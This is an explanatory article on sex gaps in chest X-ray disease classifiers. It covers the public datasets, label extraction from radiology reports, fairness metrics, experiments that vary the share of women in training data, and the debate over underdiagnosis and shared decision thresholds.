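# Sex gaps in chest X-ray classifiers and what fairness training does to them

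## How these classifiers are trained and how a sex gap is measured

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability for each disease on a fixed list, such as pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Researchers have trained most published classifiers on three large public collections of hospital images. Since 2020, several groups have found that these classifiers often perform differently for men and women, a difference called the sex gap. The size of the gap, and which sex the classifier performs worse for, depend on the disease, the image collection and the performance measure. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because they measured different things.

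### From image to finding

The usual classifier is a convolutional neural network. Its input is a grid of pixel brightnesses, which researchers first shrink: Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, used 320 by 320 pixels. The first layer slides small filters over this grid. A filter is a patch of weights, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the filter's pattern occurs (an edge, say). Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones and respond to larger and more complicated patterns. At the end the network condenses all these responses into one list of numbers, the image's features $h$. A final layer turns the features into a probability for each disease $k$:

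$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_k\cdot h+b_k)}}$$

Here $w_k$ and $b_k$ are weights specific to that disease. The probabilities need not add up to one, since a patient can have several diseases at once. Irvin and colleagues tried four network designs and got their best results from DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers. Many later sex-gap studies adopted it.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. For a single image the loss is the cross-entropy, summed over the diseases:

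$$L = -\sum_k \left[\, y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\,\right]$$

The label $y_k$ is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. A patient who has the disease adds 0.11 to the loss if the predicted probability is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all training images.

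The patient's sex appears nowhere in the formula. But anyone can split the average by sex afterwards:

$$\bar L = \pi_f \bar L_f + \pi_m \bar L_m$$

where $\pi_f$ and $\pi_m$ are the shares of images from women and men. In the CheXpert collection these are about 0.41 and 0.59. A change to the weights that raises women's average loss by 0.10 therefore still counts as progress if it cuts men's by more than 0.07. Standard training permits that trade, though whether real networks make it is a matter for experiment. Fairness training alters the loss, the data or the model to discourage such differences.

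To turn a classifier's probability into a positive or negative finding, researchers choose a threshold above which the output counts as positive, normally using validation images kept apart from training. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used the threshold with the highest F1 score for each disease. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of sick patients whom the model flags and the share of flagged patients who are sick. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) instead maximised Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, over the whole patient population. The two rules can give quite different thresholds for the same scores, which makes error rates hard to compare across studies. Under either rule, the same threshold is usually applied to men and women.

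### The three collections

Each collection comes from a single American institution. MIMIC-CXR contains all chest X-rays from 2011 to 2016 for patients who had at least one in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during those years (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*). CheXpert covers inpatients and outpatients at Stanford Hospital from 2002 to 2017. The third collection, released in *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), holds images from 1992 to 2015 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland.

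| Collection | Images | Patients | Images from women | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | 65,379 | 47.8% | Two software tools applied to radiology reports |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | 65,240 | 40.6% | One software tool applied to reports; radiologists for 200 validation and 500 test studies |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 43.5% | Text mining of reports |

The percentages are from Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who used slightly smaller copies of the first two collections and describe the figures as shares of patients. But the NIH figure equals the share of images (48,780 of 112,120) given in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020).

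The NIH collection goes by two names. The first version, ChestX-ray8, had 108,948 images and eight disease labels. Wang and colleagues then expanded it to 112,120 images and 14 diseases as ChestX-ray14. Authors mix up the names. For example, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues write "Chest-Xray8" but list 112,120 images.

A fourth dataset, the RSNA pneumonia set, consists of relabeled NIH images, so it is not an independent source. *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how 18 radiologists marked areas that might be pneumonia on 30,000 of the NIH images. Three radiologists read each of 4,527 images, and most of the rest had a single reader. Women account for 12,888 of the 29,894 usable images, or 43%. The public release, as described in *Weakly Labeled Data Augmentation for Deep Learning*, has 26,684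 images, of which 6,012 show pneumonia-related opacities. An external test uses images from a hospital or dataset that played no part in training. Testing an NIH-trained classifier on the RSNA set does not qualify, because the labels are new but the images come from the same hospital and possibly the same patients.

### Labels from reports

Software extracted the labels for most of these images from reports that radiologists had written during routine care.

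Irvin and colleagues' CheXpert labeller works in three stages. It first searches the report's summary section for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then uses rules about the sentence's grammar to classify each mention as negative ("no evidence of") or uncertain ("cannot exclude"), and counts the mention as positive if no rule applies. Finally, it combines the mentions of each disease into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if there are uncertain mentions but no positive ones, and negative if every mention is negative. It stays blank if the report never mentions the disease. In one sample report from Irvin and colleagues, "old right rib fractures" produces a positive label for fracture, "no focal consolidation" produces a negative label for consolidation, and a pattern that "can be seen with an atypical infection" produces an uncertain label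 for pneumonia.

The labeller assigns No Finding when it marks no disease as positive or uncertain, so a mistake on any disease can make the No Finding label wrong.

In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) ran this labeller and a second tool, NegBio, on the MIMIC-CXR reports and marked the cases where the two disagreed. Wang and colleagues used two older programs to find disease names in the NIH reports and wrote their own rules to discard negated and uncertain mentions. In their example, "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple text search may connect "clear of" with only the first disease, whereas a rule that follows the grammar negates all three.

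Anyone who trains a classifier on CheXpert must decide how to treat its uncertain labels. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air), 12.8% of the training studies are labeled uncertain and 6.8% positive. Larrazabal et al. and Seyyed-Kalantari et al. both counted uncertain labels as negative, so about two thirds of the possible consolidation cases became negative examples.

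### The measures

Write $S$ for the model's score, $\tau$ for the threshold and $Y$ for the label, 1 for sick and 0 for healthy. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{sick}} > S_{\text{healthy}}) + \tfrac12 P(S_{\text{sick}} = S_{\text{healthy}})$$

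Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate do:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = P(S\ge\tau \mid Y=1) = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{False-positive rate} = P(S\ge\tau \mid Y=0) = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

The letters count true and false positives and negatives. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of the patients with a score of 0.3, about 30% should be sick, or $P(Y=1\mid S=s)=s$. To put a number on the failure, researchers sort the scores into bins and compute the expected calibration error,

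$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\bar y_b - \bar s_b\,\right|$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ patients, $\bar y_b$ is the share of them who are sick and $\bar s_b$ is their mean score.

For any of these measures $M$, the sex gap is $M_{\text{male}} - M_{\text{female}}$. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues subtract the other way, so their signs need flipping. A positive gap in sensitivity means the model misses disease more often in women, and a positive gap in the false-positive rate means it gives false alarms more often for men. For the No Finding label, however, a false positive is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy, so a positive gap in the false-positive rate means the model misses disease more often in men.

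Equalized odds requires both error rates to match:

$$\text{Sensitivity}_m=\text{Sensitivity}_f \quad\text{and}\quad \text{FPR}_m=\text{FPR}_f$$

It sounds like a modest demand, but as Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, point out, an imperfect model cannot combine a probabilistic version of it with calibration in both groups if the disease is more common in one of them. The reason takes a few lines. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean score of the sick and $\mu_0$ that of the healthy, and suppose that both are the same for men and women, which is the probabilistic version. In a calibrated group with disease frequency $q$ the mean score equals $q$, so

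$$q = q\,\mu_1 + (1-q)\,\mu_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_1}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both sexes, so $q$ must be too, unless the model is perfect, with $\mu_0=0$ and $\mu_1=1$.

### One model, fair and unfair

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A model scores eight men and eight women, half of them sick:

| | Scores of the sick | Scores of the healthy |
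|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.25 |
| Women | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 |

Each woman's score is 0.20 lower than that of the man in the same position, so the order within each sex is the same. Within each sex, the sick patient scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. AUROC is therefore 0.875 for both sexes, and the sex gap in AUROC is zero.

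At a shared threshold of 0.55, the model flags three of the four sick men but only two of the four sick women, and one of the four healthy men but none of the healthy women. Sensitivity is 0.75 for men and 0.50 for women, and the false-positive rate is 0.25 for men and 0 for women. Both gaps are therefore +0.25, and the model violates equalized odds. It is also miscalibrated for women, whose mean score is 0.36 although half of them are sick. Two auditors could both calculate correctly and still disagree about this model, because it is fair by AUROC and unfair by error rates.

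The women have more missed disease and the men have more false alarms. As Zhang and colleagues point out, nobody can say which group such a model disadvantages without knowing how harmful each kind of error is. A threshold of 0.35 for women would equalise both rates here, but it would mean treating the same score differently in the two sexes.

Real models show the same pattern. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) tested up to 117 models per image collection and found no significant sex gap in AUROC on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert or the NIH images. The gap in the false-positive rate was significant in 93 of 117 models on MIMIC-CXR and 55 of 117 on CheXpert, but in none of the 54 on the NIH images. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, 8 of 54 models had a significant AUROC gap, with corrected p-values from 0.016 to 0.043. Seven of those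 eight detect cardiomegaly, and they ranked women more accurately than men, with gaps between −0.023 and −0.036.

### Sex in the records and in the image

All of this work depends on a sex field with two values, male and female. In the RSNA set, it is in the image file's metadata. For MIMIC-CXR, researchers get it by linking the images to MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from the same hospital, as in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The field has no value for intersex patients and cannot distinguish anatomy from gender identity.

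Some papers use the word "gender" instead of "sex." Larrazabal and colleagues did so to follow the NIH dataset paper, but added that "sex" might be more accurate because anatomy shows in an X-ray. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) uses both words in its title. Both refer to the same kind of record in the data, and "sex" is the better name for it.

A network can pick up a patient's sex from the X-ray without being given the sex field. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) trained networks to distinguish female from male patients, and they did so with nearly perfect AUROC in three datasets. In an example from a female patient, heat maps of the image regions behind the predictions highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades.

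Those networks were trained to predict sex. Sex encoding, by contrast, is how well a patient's sex can be predicted from the internal features of a model trained only to detect disease. To measure it, Yang and colleagues froze a trained disease model, computed the features $h$ for each image and fitted a logistic regression from $h$ to the recorded sex. The AUROC of that regression is the degree of encoding. As Yang and colleagues note, a high AUROC shows that the features contain information about sex, but not that the model uses it to predict disease.

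### How sure anyone can be of a gap

The measured gap depends on which patients are in the test set, and a different sample would give a different gap. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges would contain the true gap in 95% of repeated samples. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no gap, but also with every other value in the interval.

For sensitivity, the interval is approximately the observed gap plus or minus

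$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_m(1-s_m)}{n_m}+\frac{s_f(1-s_f)}{n_f}}$$

where $s_m$ and $s_f$ are the two sensitivities and $n_m$ and $n_f$ the numbers of *sick* men and women. Suppose that sensitivity is 0.80 for men and 0.75 for women. With 50 sick patients of each sex, the gap of +0.05 has an interval from −0.11 to +0.21, which says next to nothing. With 5,000 of each it runs from +0.03 to +0.07. Rare diseases shrink a test set quickly. Pneumonia is positive in 2.4% of CheXpert's training studies, so 10,000 similar studies would hold about 244 cases, perhaps 100 of them in women.

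Sex gaps in AUROC are also hard to measure precisely with small test sets. On CheXpert's 200 validation studies, Irvin and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.818 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) in one of their models, with an interval from 0.759 to 0.877 for both sexes combined. If such a set were split into equal halves by sex, the margin for the difference between the two AUROCs would be roughly twice as wide, at about ±0.12. Even large studies can miss small gaps. In one analysis in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, which compared men and women within hospital strata, the median model needed a mean AUROC gap of 0.035 to reach significance, so a finding of "no significant gap" there does not rule out a real gap of 0.02.

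Published intervals also measure different kinds of uncertainty. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points and reported the spread, for example 0.903 ± 0.002 for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR. That spread includes variation from training but not from which patients ended up in the test set. Zhang and colleagues used the bootstrap to cover both. They redrew the test images at random, with repeats allowed, along with their five trained models, and recalculated the results, 250 times in all. Even then, images of the same patient are not independent, and an interval that treats them as images of different people will be too narrow. One patient in the RSNA set has 75 radiographs.

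### Candidate causes

Some reported gaps may be sampling noise. The labeling software, or the radiologists who wrote the reports, may make more mistakes for one sex. Breast tissue may hide or imitate disease in the image. Chest drains, ECG wires and other devices may act as shortcuts, features that correlate with a diagnosis in the data without being signs of the disease, and may be more common in one sex. A disease may be more frequent or more advanced in one sex, which would shift that sex's scores relative to a shared threshold. Fewer than half of the images in each of the three collections are of women, so a network may learn their anatomy less well.

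## Training on mostly male or mostly female images: the 2020 experiment

In 2020 Larrazabal and colleagues varied the proportion of women in the training data to test whether a classifier does worse on women when it trains on fewer of them. Classifiers did worse on each sex when the training images came mostly from the other. But the drop in performance appeared at sex ratios far more unbalanced than those in the public datasets, and later tests have mostly found small effects.

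### The experiment

The main experiment trained a DenseNet-121 on the NIH images. Larrazabal and colleagues started with weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and then trained the network on X-rays from men only, from women only, or from a mix with 25, 50 or 75% women. They drew the images at random but required men and women to contribute the same number of images for each disease. Otherwise a male-only training set might have contained more cases of some diseases than a female-only one, and they could not have separated the effect of sex from the effect of having more cases.

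Every split contained 48,568 images regardless of the sex ratio, so each added image of a woman replaced one of a man. The team measured every model's AUROC separately for men and women, and repeated the procedure with 20 different random splits.

Models trained only on men did consistently worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. When only 25% of the training images came from one sex, performance on that sex, averaged over all diseases, was significantly worse than with balanced training. However, training only on one sex did not produce significantly different results for patients of that sex than balanced training did. The same tendency appeared on CheXpert, with 27,147 images per split, and with two other convolutional networks, ResNet and Inception-v3.

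The article shows its AUROC values only in plots, so it gives no exact figures for the size of the losses. For pneumothorax and atelectasis, the two diseases it plots at every mix, it reports the significance level from a Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the 20 results from one mix and the 20 from another. If every run with the first mix beats every run with the second, the p-value is the same whether their AUROCs differ by 0.001 or 0.1. The 20 splits also come from one pool of patients and share many images, so the p-values show that the effect recurs across reshuffles of the NIH collection, but not that it would recur at another hospital. A later team, whose COVID-19 study is discussed below, described the worsening in the 2020 results as "not large".

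A balanced training set has half as many images of women as a female-only set of the same size, yet classifiers trained on it performed about as well on women. Larrazabal and colleagues concluded that diversity adds information and helps the classifier generalise. Diminishing returns would explain the result equally well. Once a network has enough images of women, further ones add little, so replacing them with images of men does not reduce its performance on women. Training a female-only model on half as many images could have distinguished between the two explanations, but the article describes no such run.

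In response to these findings, Larrazabal and colleagues called on regulators to make explicit recommendations on sex balance. They pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on computer-aided diagnosis did not mention sex among the variables that should describe a test population.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Write $A_g(p)$ for the AUROC on test patients of sex $g$ when a share $p$ of the training images comes from women. The 2020 experiment held the test group fixed and changed the training mix. For women, the cost of leaving them out altogether is

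$$A_f(0.5) - A_f(0)$$

The sex gap, $A_m(p) - A_f(p)$, holds the model fixed and compares the two test groups. A high cost of leaving women out says very little about the size of the sex gap. These invented numbers fit everything that Larrazabal and colleagues found:

| Women in training | AUROC, men | AUROC, women | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.80 | +0.08 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.84 | +0.04 |
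| 100% | 0.85 | 0.84 | +0.01 |

The model performs worse on either sex when the training data exclude that sex, but balanced data work as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. The model ranks men more accurately than women at every mix, even when trained only on women. Balancing the data removes only the part of the gap that imbalance added, which was 0.04 in this experiment.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, noted that in the 2020 results, models still performed poorly on some groups even when trained only on those groups. Their re-analysis of the NIH images found the same for women with pneumothorax. According to the 2020 article's title, imbalance "produces biased classifiers". The article's data support that claim for lopsided training sets, but they do not show that imbalance explains the gaps in classifiers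 trained on the collections as they are.

### The COVID-19 study

Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues asked the same question about COVID-19 screening in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (2022) and concluded that sex had no significant influence. They took 700 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a private hospital group, HM Hospitals, and varied the share of women from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They added 700 control images from the RSNA set, always half from men and half from women. The controls were patients without lung disease, patients with other pneumonias, or a mixture of both. They trained a DenseNet-161 five times on each mix to distinguish COVID-19 patients from controls.

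| Task | Lowest mean accuracy | Highest mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or normal | 0.976 (60% women) | 0.984 (10% women) |
| COVID-19 or other pneumonia | 0.972 (100% women) | 0.989 (0% women) |
| COVID-19 or either control | 0.970 (60% women) | 0.986 (0% women) |

The standard deviations are around 0.01, so these differences are close to noise. The spread in the first row is equivalent to about two images in a test set of 280.

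This study's design could hardly have detected the effect reported in 2020, so its apparent failure to replicate that result is weak evidence against it. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues reported accuracy for men and women together, so a gain for one sex could have offset a loss for the other. By their description, each test set was a fifth of the same 1,400 images, so it would have had the same mix of patients as the training set. A model trained without any female COVID-19 patients would then have been tested without any.

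All the COVID-19 images came from one source and all the controls from another, so a network could reach 97% by recognising the hospital, for instance from the way its machines render contrast. This shortcut works equally well for both sexes. The design also tied sex to diagnosis, since every woman in the training data was a control when all the COVID-19 patients were men. Larrazabal's team had avoided this by equalising the cases of each disease.

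Sex gaps do occur in COVID-19 detection. A 2024 benchmark, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, tested ten models on data from an independent British hospital and scored men and women separately. AUROC was higher for men, significantly so in five of the ten models, and the models missed a larger share of COVID-19 cases in women than in men. The benchmark did not vary the sex mix of the training data, so its results cannot show whether imbalance caused the gap.

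### Newer tests of the training mix

In December 2025, Alloula, Jones and colleagues reported a better-controlled test in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They first trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on 33,237 MIMIC-CXR images, without controlling the mix of sexes. They then continued training it on equal-sized sets in which the share of women ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, with nine runs per mix. They fitted a straight line to the results and averaged its slope over the two sexes.

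Raising the share of training images from a patient's own sex from none to all increased AUROC by 0.002. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, rose by 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Dividing the patients at random, as a control, changed both measures by 0.000. The mix of portable and fixed X-ray machines changed AUROC by 0.016, eight times the effect of sex. When Alloula and colleagues retrained only the network's final layer, the effect of sex on AUROC disappeared.

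Their explanation concerns the network's features $h$. Take patients with the same diagnosis and compare how the features of men and women are distributed. The total variation distance $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference, over all possible regions of the feature space, between the probability that a man's features fall in the region and the probability that a woman's do. A final layer does nothing but divide this space into a "sick" and a "healthy" region. If $\varepsilon$ is small, any such division produces nearly the same error rates in both sexes, so a change of training mix cannot help one sex much without helping the other. For two final layers fitted on different mixes, with balanced accuracies $\text{Acc}'$ and $\text{Acc}''$ overall and $\text{Acc}'_g$ and $\text{Acc}''_g$ for sex $g$, they proved that

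$$|\text{Acc}'_g - \text{Acc}''_g| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

The bound is loose. It was between 0 and 0.25 for most of the groupings they examined, while the measured effect of sex was 0.004 even when the whole network could change. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the effect is small, and the theorem offers a reason for it. Larrazabal and colleagues had also attributed their result to differences between male and female images, but they did not measure how far apart the two sexes were in the network's features.

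The two studies found effects of different sizes partly because their networks had different starting points. Alloula's networks had already trained on tens of thousands of X-rays from both sexes before the mix changed, whereas the 2020 networks had trained only on photographs. When Alloula and colleagues skipped that first stage and trained on each mix from the beginning, the loss changed with the mix about ten times as steeply as when they retrained only the final layer, across the attributes they studied. Smaller training sets also made the mix matter slightly more. So the 2020 result probably holds for a team that trains a new classifier on one sex, but has little bearing on a team that adapts an existing chest X-ray model.

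Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, found that performance depended much more on the sex mix of the training images in a different kind of program, the anomaly detector. An anomaly detector trains only on healthy images and gives a high score to anything that looks unlike them. If few of those images come from women, healthy women look unusual and the detector raises more false alarms for them. On all three public collections, performance changed almost linearly with the proportion of men and women in the training images. As the share of images from a patient's own sex went from none to all, performance rose by 0.050 for men and 0.089 for women.

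Training on equal numbers of men and women did not make these detectors fair. On the NIH images, they scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women, a sex gap of +0.11. The gap there was smallest when the training images were all of women. On CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, Meissen and colleagues found the smallest gaps with 70% and 80% women, respectively.

Those scores differ from ordinary AUROCs because, at each threshold, Meissen and colleagues computed sensitivity over all patients but the false-positive rate over one sex only. Their measure for women therefore falls when the scores of healthy women shift upwards, even if the ranking among women stays the same. When they calculated AUROC within each sex in the usual way on the NIH images, adding images of one sex no longer improved the result for that sex, and adding images of men left the results for both sexes the same or worse.

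### What a mild imbalance could do

Larrazabal and colleagues tested training sets with 25% and 50% women but none in between, where all three collections fall. If performance for women changed linearly between those two points, training on the NIH collection, which is 43.5% women, would lower it by about a quarter as much as training on the 25% mix does, compared with the 50% mix. The true drop is probably smaller, because performance for women is flat above 50% and likely starts to level off below that point.

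The two later studies allow a rough estimate in absolute terms. CheXpert is 9.4 percentage points short of half women. Multiplying that shortfall by the slopes gives the loss for women and the gain for men, and their sum is what the imbalance adds to the sex gap:

| Collection | Women | Added to the gap, slopes of Alloula and colleagues | Added to the gap, slopes of Meissen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
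| MIMIC-CXR | 47.8% | +0.0001 | +0.003 |
| NIH | 43.5% | +0.0003 | +0.009 |
| CheXpert | 40.6% | +0.0004 | +0.013 |

The first column is likely to be too low for a disease classifier trained from scratch, because it comes from one disease and from networks that had already trained on both sexes. The second is likely to be too high for an ordinary disease classifier, because it comes from anomaly detectors and a measure that also picks up shifts in the scores. A contribution of about 0.01 is a reasonable ceiling for a typical disease, and most test sets are too small to detect a gap of that size.

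Gaps measured in practice are compatible with this. On the official NIH test set, *CLARiTy* (2025) reported average AUROCs of 0.809 for men and 0.806 for women at its lower image resolution, and 0.825 and 0.824 at the higher one. It gave no confidence intervals, and an average over diseases can hide gaps that favor men for some diseases and women for others. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found no significant AUROC gaps on its three collections, which also fits.

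*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a larger gap on CheXpert, with an AUROC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women (+0.055). The article links this gap to the 65.6% share of men in its data, but it includes no model trained on a different mix of men and women. Even the steeper slopes predict only +0.02 from an imbalance of that size, so more than half of the gap would need another cause.

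The overall share of women can understate the imbalance for a particular disease. In the MIMIC-CXR sample that Alloula and colleagues used, 49% of the images were from women, but pleural effusion appeared in 20% of women's images and 25% of men's, so women supplied only about 43% of the positive examples. For a disease that is much rarer in one sex, the shortage of cases could be as severe as in the 25% mix. The 2020 experiment did not test this because it gave both sexes equal numbers of cases.

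## Missed disease in women: the underdiagnosis studies and the dispute over labels

The concern that chest X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in women comes largely from two studies by one research group in 2020 and 2021. Both counted errors at a fixed threshold. Critics answered that a shared threshold or faulty labels could make a model appear to miss more disease in women even if it performed equally well on images of both sexes. A later measurement found a sex gap in missed disease of two percentage points on MIMIC-CXR and none on CheXpert. But the labels come from radiologists' reports, and none of these studies checked whether the reports leave out more disease in women.

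### Sensitivity gaps in *CheXclusion*

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained five DenseNet-121 models on each of the three public collections. They trained five more on a pooled set of 707,626 images, using only the eight labels that all three collections share. For each label, they subtracted the share of sick men the model flagged from the share of sick women it flagged. They then averaged the absolute differences across labels.

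| Data | Average gap | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Labels on which women did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.072 | 0.011 (fluid in the lungs) | 0.151 (enlarged cardiomediastinum) | 10 of 13 |
| CheXpert | 0.062 | 0.000 (fluid in the lungs) | 0.139 (consolidation) | 7 of 13 |
| NIH | 0.190 | 0.001 (mass) | 0.393 (cardiomegaly) | 8 of 14 |
| Pooled | 0.045 | 0.001 (pleural effusion) | 0.105 (pneumonia) | 4 of 7 |

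The counts in the last column leave out the "No Finding" label. Enlarged cardiomediastinum means a widened heart and central chest. The article shows the direction of the largest gaps only in plots.

These gaps may be twice the actual differences in sensitivity. The article calculates a disparity for each sex by subtracting the other sex's sensitivity from its own, then defines the gap for a label as the difference between the two disparities. If sensitivity is 0.80 for men and 0.75 for women, the disparities are +0.05 and −0.05, so the gap is 0.10. If the table follows this definition exactly, the actual difference in sensitivity between the sexes on MIMIC-CXR averages 0.036.

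Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call women "universally the least favored subgroup". By their count that is true in all four datasets, but in three of them the margin is only one or two labels. In the fourth, MIMIC-CXR, women were less favored on 10 of 13 labels. Even that is weak evidence of a general pattern, since 13 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. The published intervals don't resolve this because they reflect only the randomness of training. The NIH figures are probably the least reliable, because that test set had 6,373 images, against 22,274 for CheXpert and 36,421 for MIMIC-CXR, and therefore few cases of the rarer diseases.

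Pooling the collections produced the smallest average gap, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that mixing sources reduces the effect of any one hospital's biases. The averages are only roughly comparable, because the pooled one covers fewer labels and omits enlarged cardiomediastinum, which had the largest gap on MIMIC-CXR.

The study also tested whether sensitivity is lower for a group on diseases where it makes up a smaller share of the cases. For each group, the team correlated the sensitivity gap with the group's share of cases across labels. Six of the 33 correlations were significant, all for age or race groups and none for sex. Because there were 33 tests, each needed a p-value below 0.0015. With 14 labels, that requires a correlation of about 0.76, so a moderate correlation between women's share of cases and their sensitivity gap would not have been significant.

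On the NIH images, women accounted for 45% of the cases of each of three diseases, but the sex gaps in sensitivity differed in direction. They favored men for consolidation (+0.155) and nodules (+0.079), and women for pneumothorax (−0.047). The share of cases cannot explain this difference, though sampling noise might.

### When a false positive is a missed disease

In the follow-up study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues looked at a single label, No Finding. They reused the earlier models, except for the NIH model, which they retrained to include that label.

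A false positive on the No Finding label is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy, so the team used the label's false-positive rate as the underdiagnosis rate. A false negative on this label means that the model classified a healthy patient as sick.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose this measure with triage in mind. A hospital that used a classifier to sort its queue would move patients labeled healthy to the back. A patient labeled with the wrong disease would still see a doctor, who could correct the error. The measure therefore doesn't count a patient as underdiagnosed if the model labels a pneumothorax as pneumonia.

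Women had the higher underdiagnosis rate on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the pooled data, which makes the sex gap negative there. Men had the higher rate on the NIH images. The article plots the rates by sex but doesn't list them. On MIMIC-CXR, the models underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than white women, and in every dataset the women they underdiagnosed most often were under 40.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues offer several reasons why the NIH data might differ. The NIH hospital admits only patients with an illness under study there. Its collection has no side views, and its labels come from different software. The "No Finding" label also has a different meaning there because the list of diseases to rule out is different.

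In all the datasets, the sex with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. The team argued that random errors would have raised both rates, and concluded that the models were selectively labeling women healthy. The pattern is evidence against the idea that the models are simply noisier for women. But it also appears when one sex's scores are slightly higher than the other's and both sexes share a threshold, as in the invented example of eight men and eight women.

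Women fared better than men on another measure in the same article. Among patients the model classified as healthy, a smaller share of the women than of the men were sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute such reversals to prevalence, since a No Finding result is more likely to be right for a group in which a smaller share of people are sick. That explanation implies that a smaller share of the women had a recorded disease.

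### One threshold for two groups

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the study could not tell a biased model from biased data. They listed three ways in which patient groups in these collections may differ:

- Population shift: the groups differ in make-up, for instance in age.
- Prevalence shift: disease is more common in one group.
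- Annotation shift: the same image gets a different label depending on the patient's group, for instance because doctors overlook a disease more often in women.

Under the first two, the link between what the image shows and the correct label may be the same for everyone, and a single threshold will still produce unequal error rates. To see why, let $s$ be a calibrated model's probability of No Finding, and $q$ the share of the patient's group who have no finding. Let $\Lambda$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the image's features are in a healthy patient than in a sick one. Bayes' rule gives

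$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \Lambda \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Bernhardt and colleagues report that in CheXpert the No Finding label applies to 7% of white women over 40 and 15% of those under 40. If the threshold is 0.30 and the model can infer age group from the image, it will label an older woman No Finding only when her image is at least 5.7 times as likely to occur in a healthy patient as in a sick one, compared with 2.4 times for a younger woman. A larger share of sick younger women will therefore be underdiagnosed, even though every probability is correct. The same would happen between the sexes if a larger share of women than men had clear X-rays.

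Separate thresholds would remove this part of the gap, but the 2021 article had already argued against them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues pointed out that small groups leave too little data to set a threshold, and that the number of thresholds multiplies with every added attribute. Equalising both error rates can also require deliberately making results worse for one group. These objections are strong for combinations of race, age and insurance but weaker for sex alone, which involves two large groups and two thresholds.

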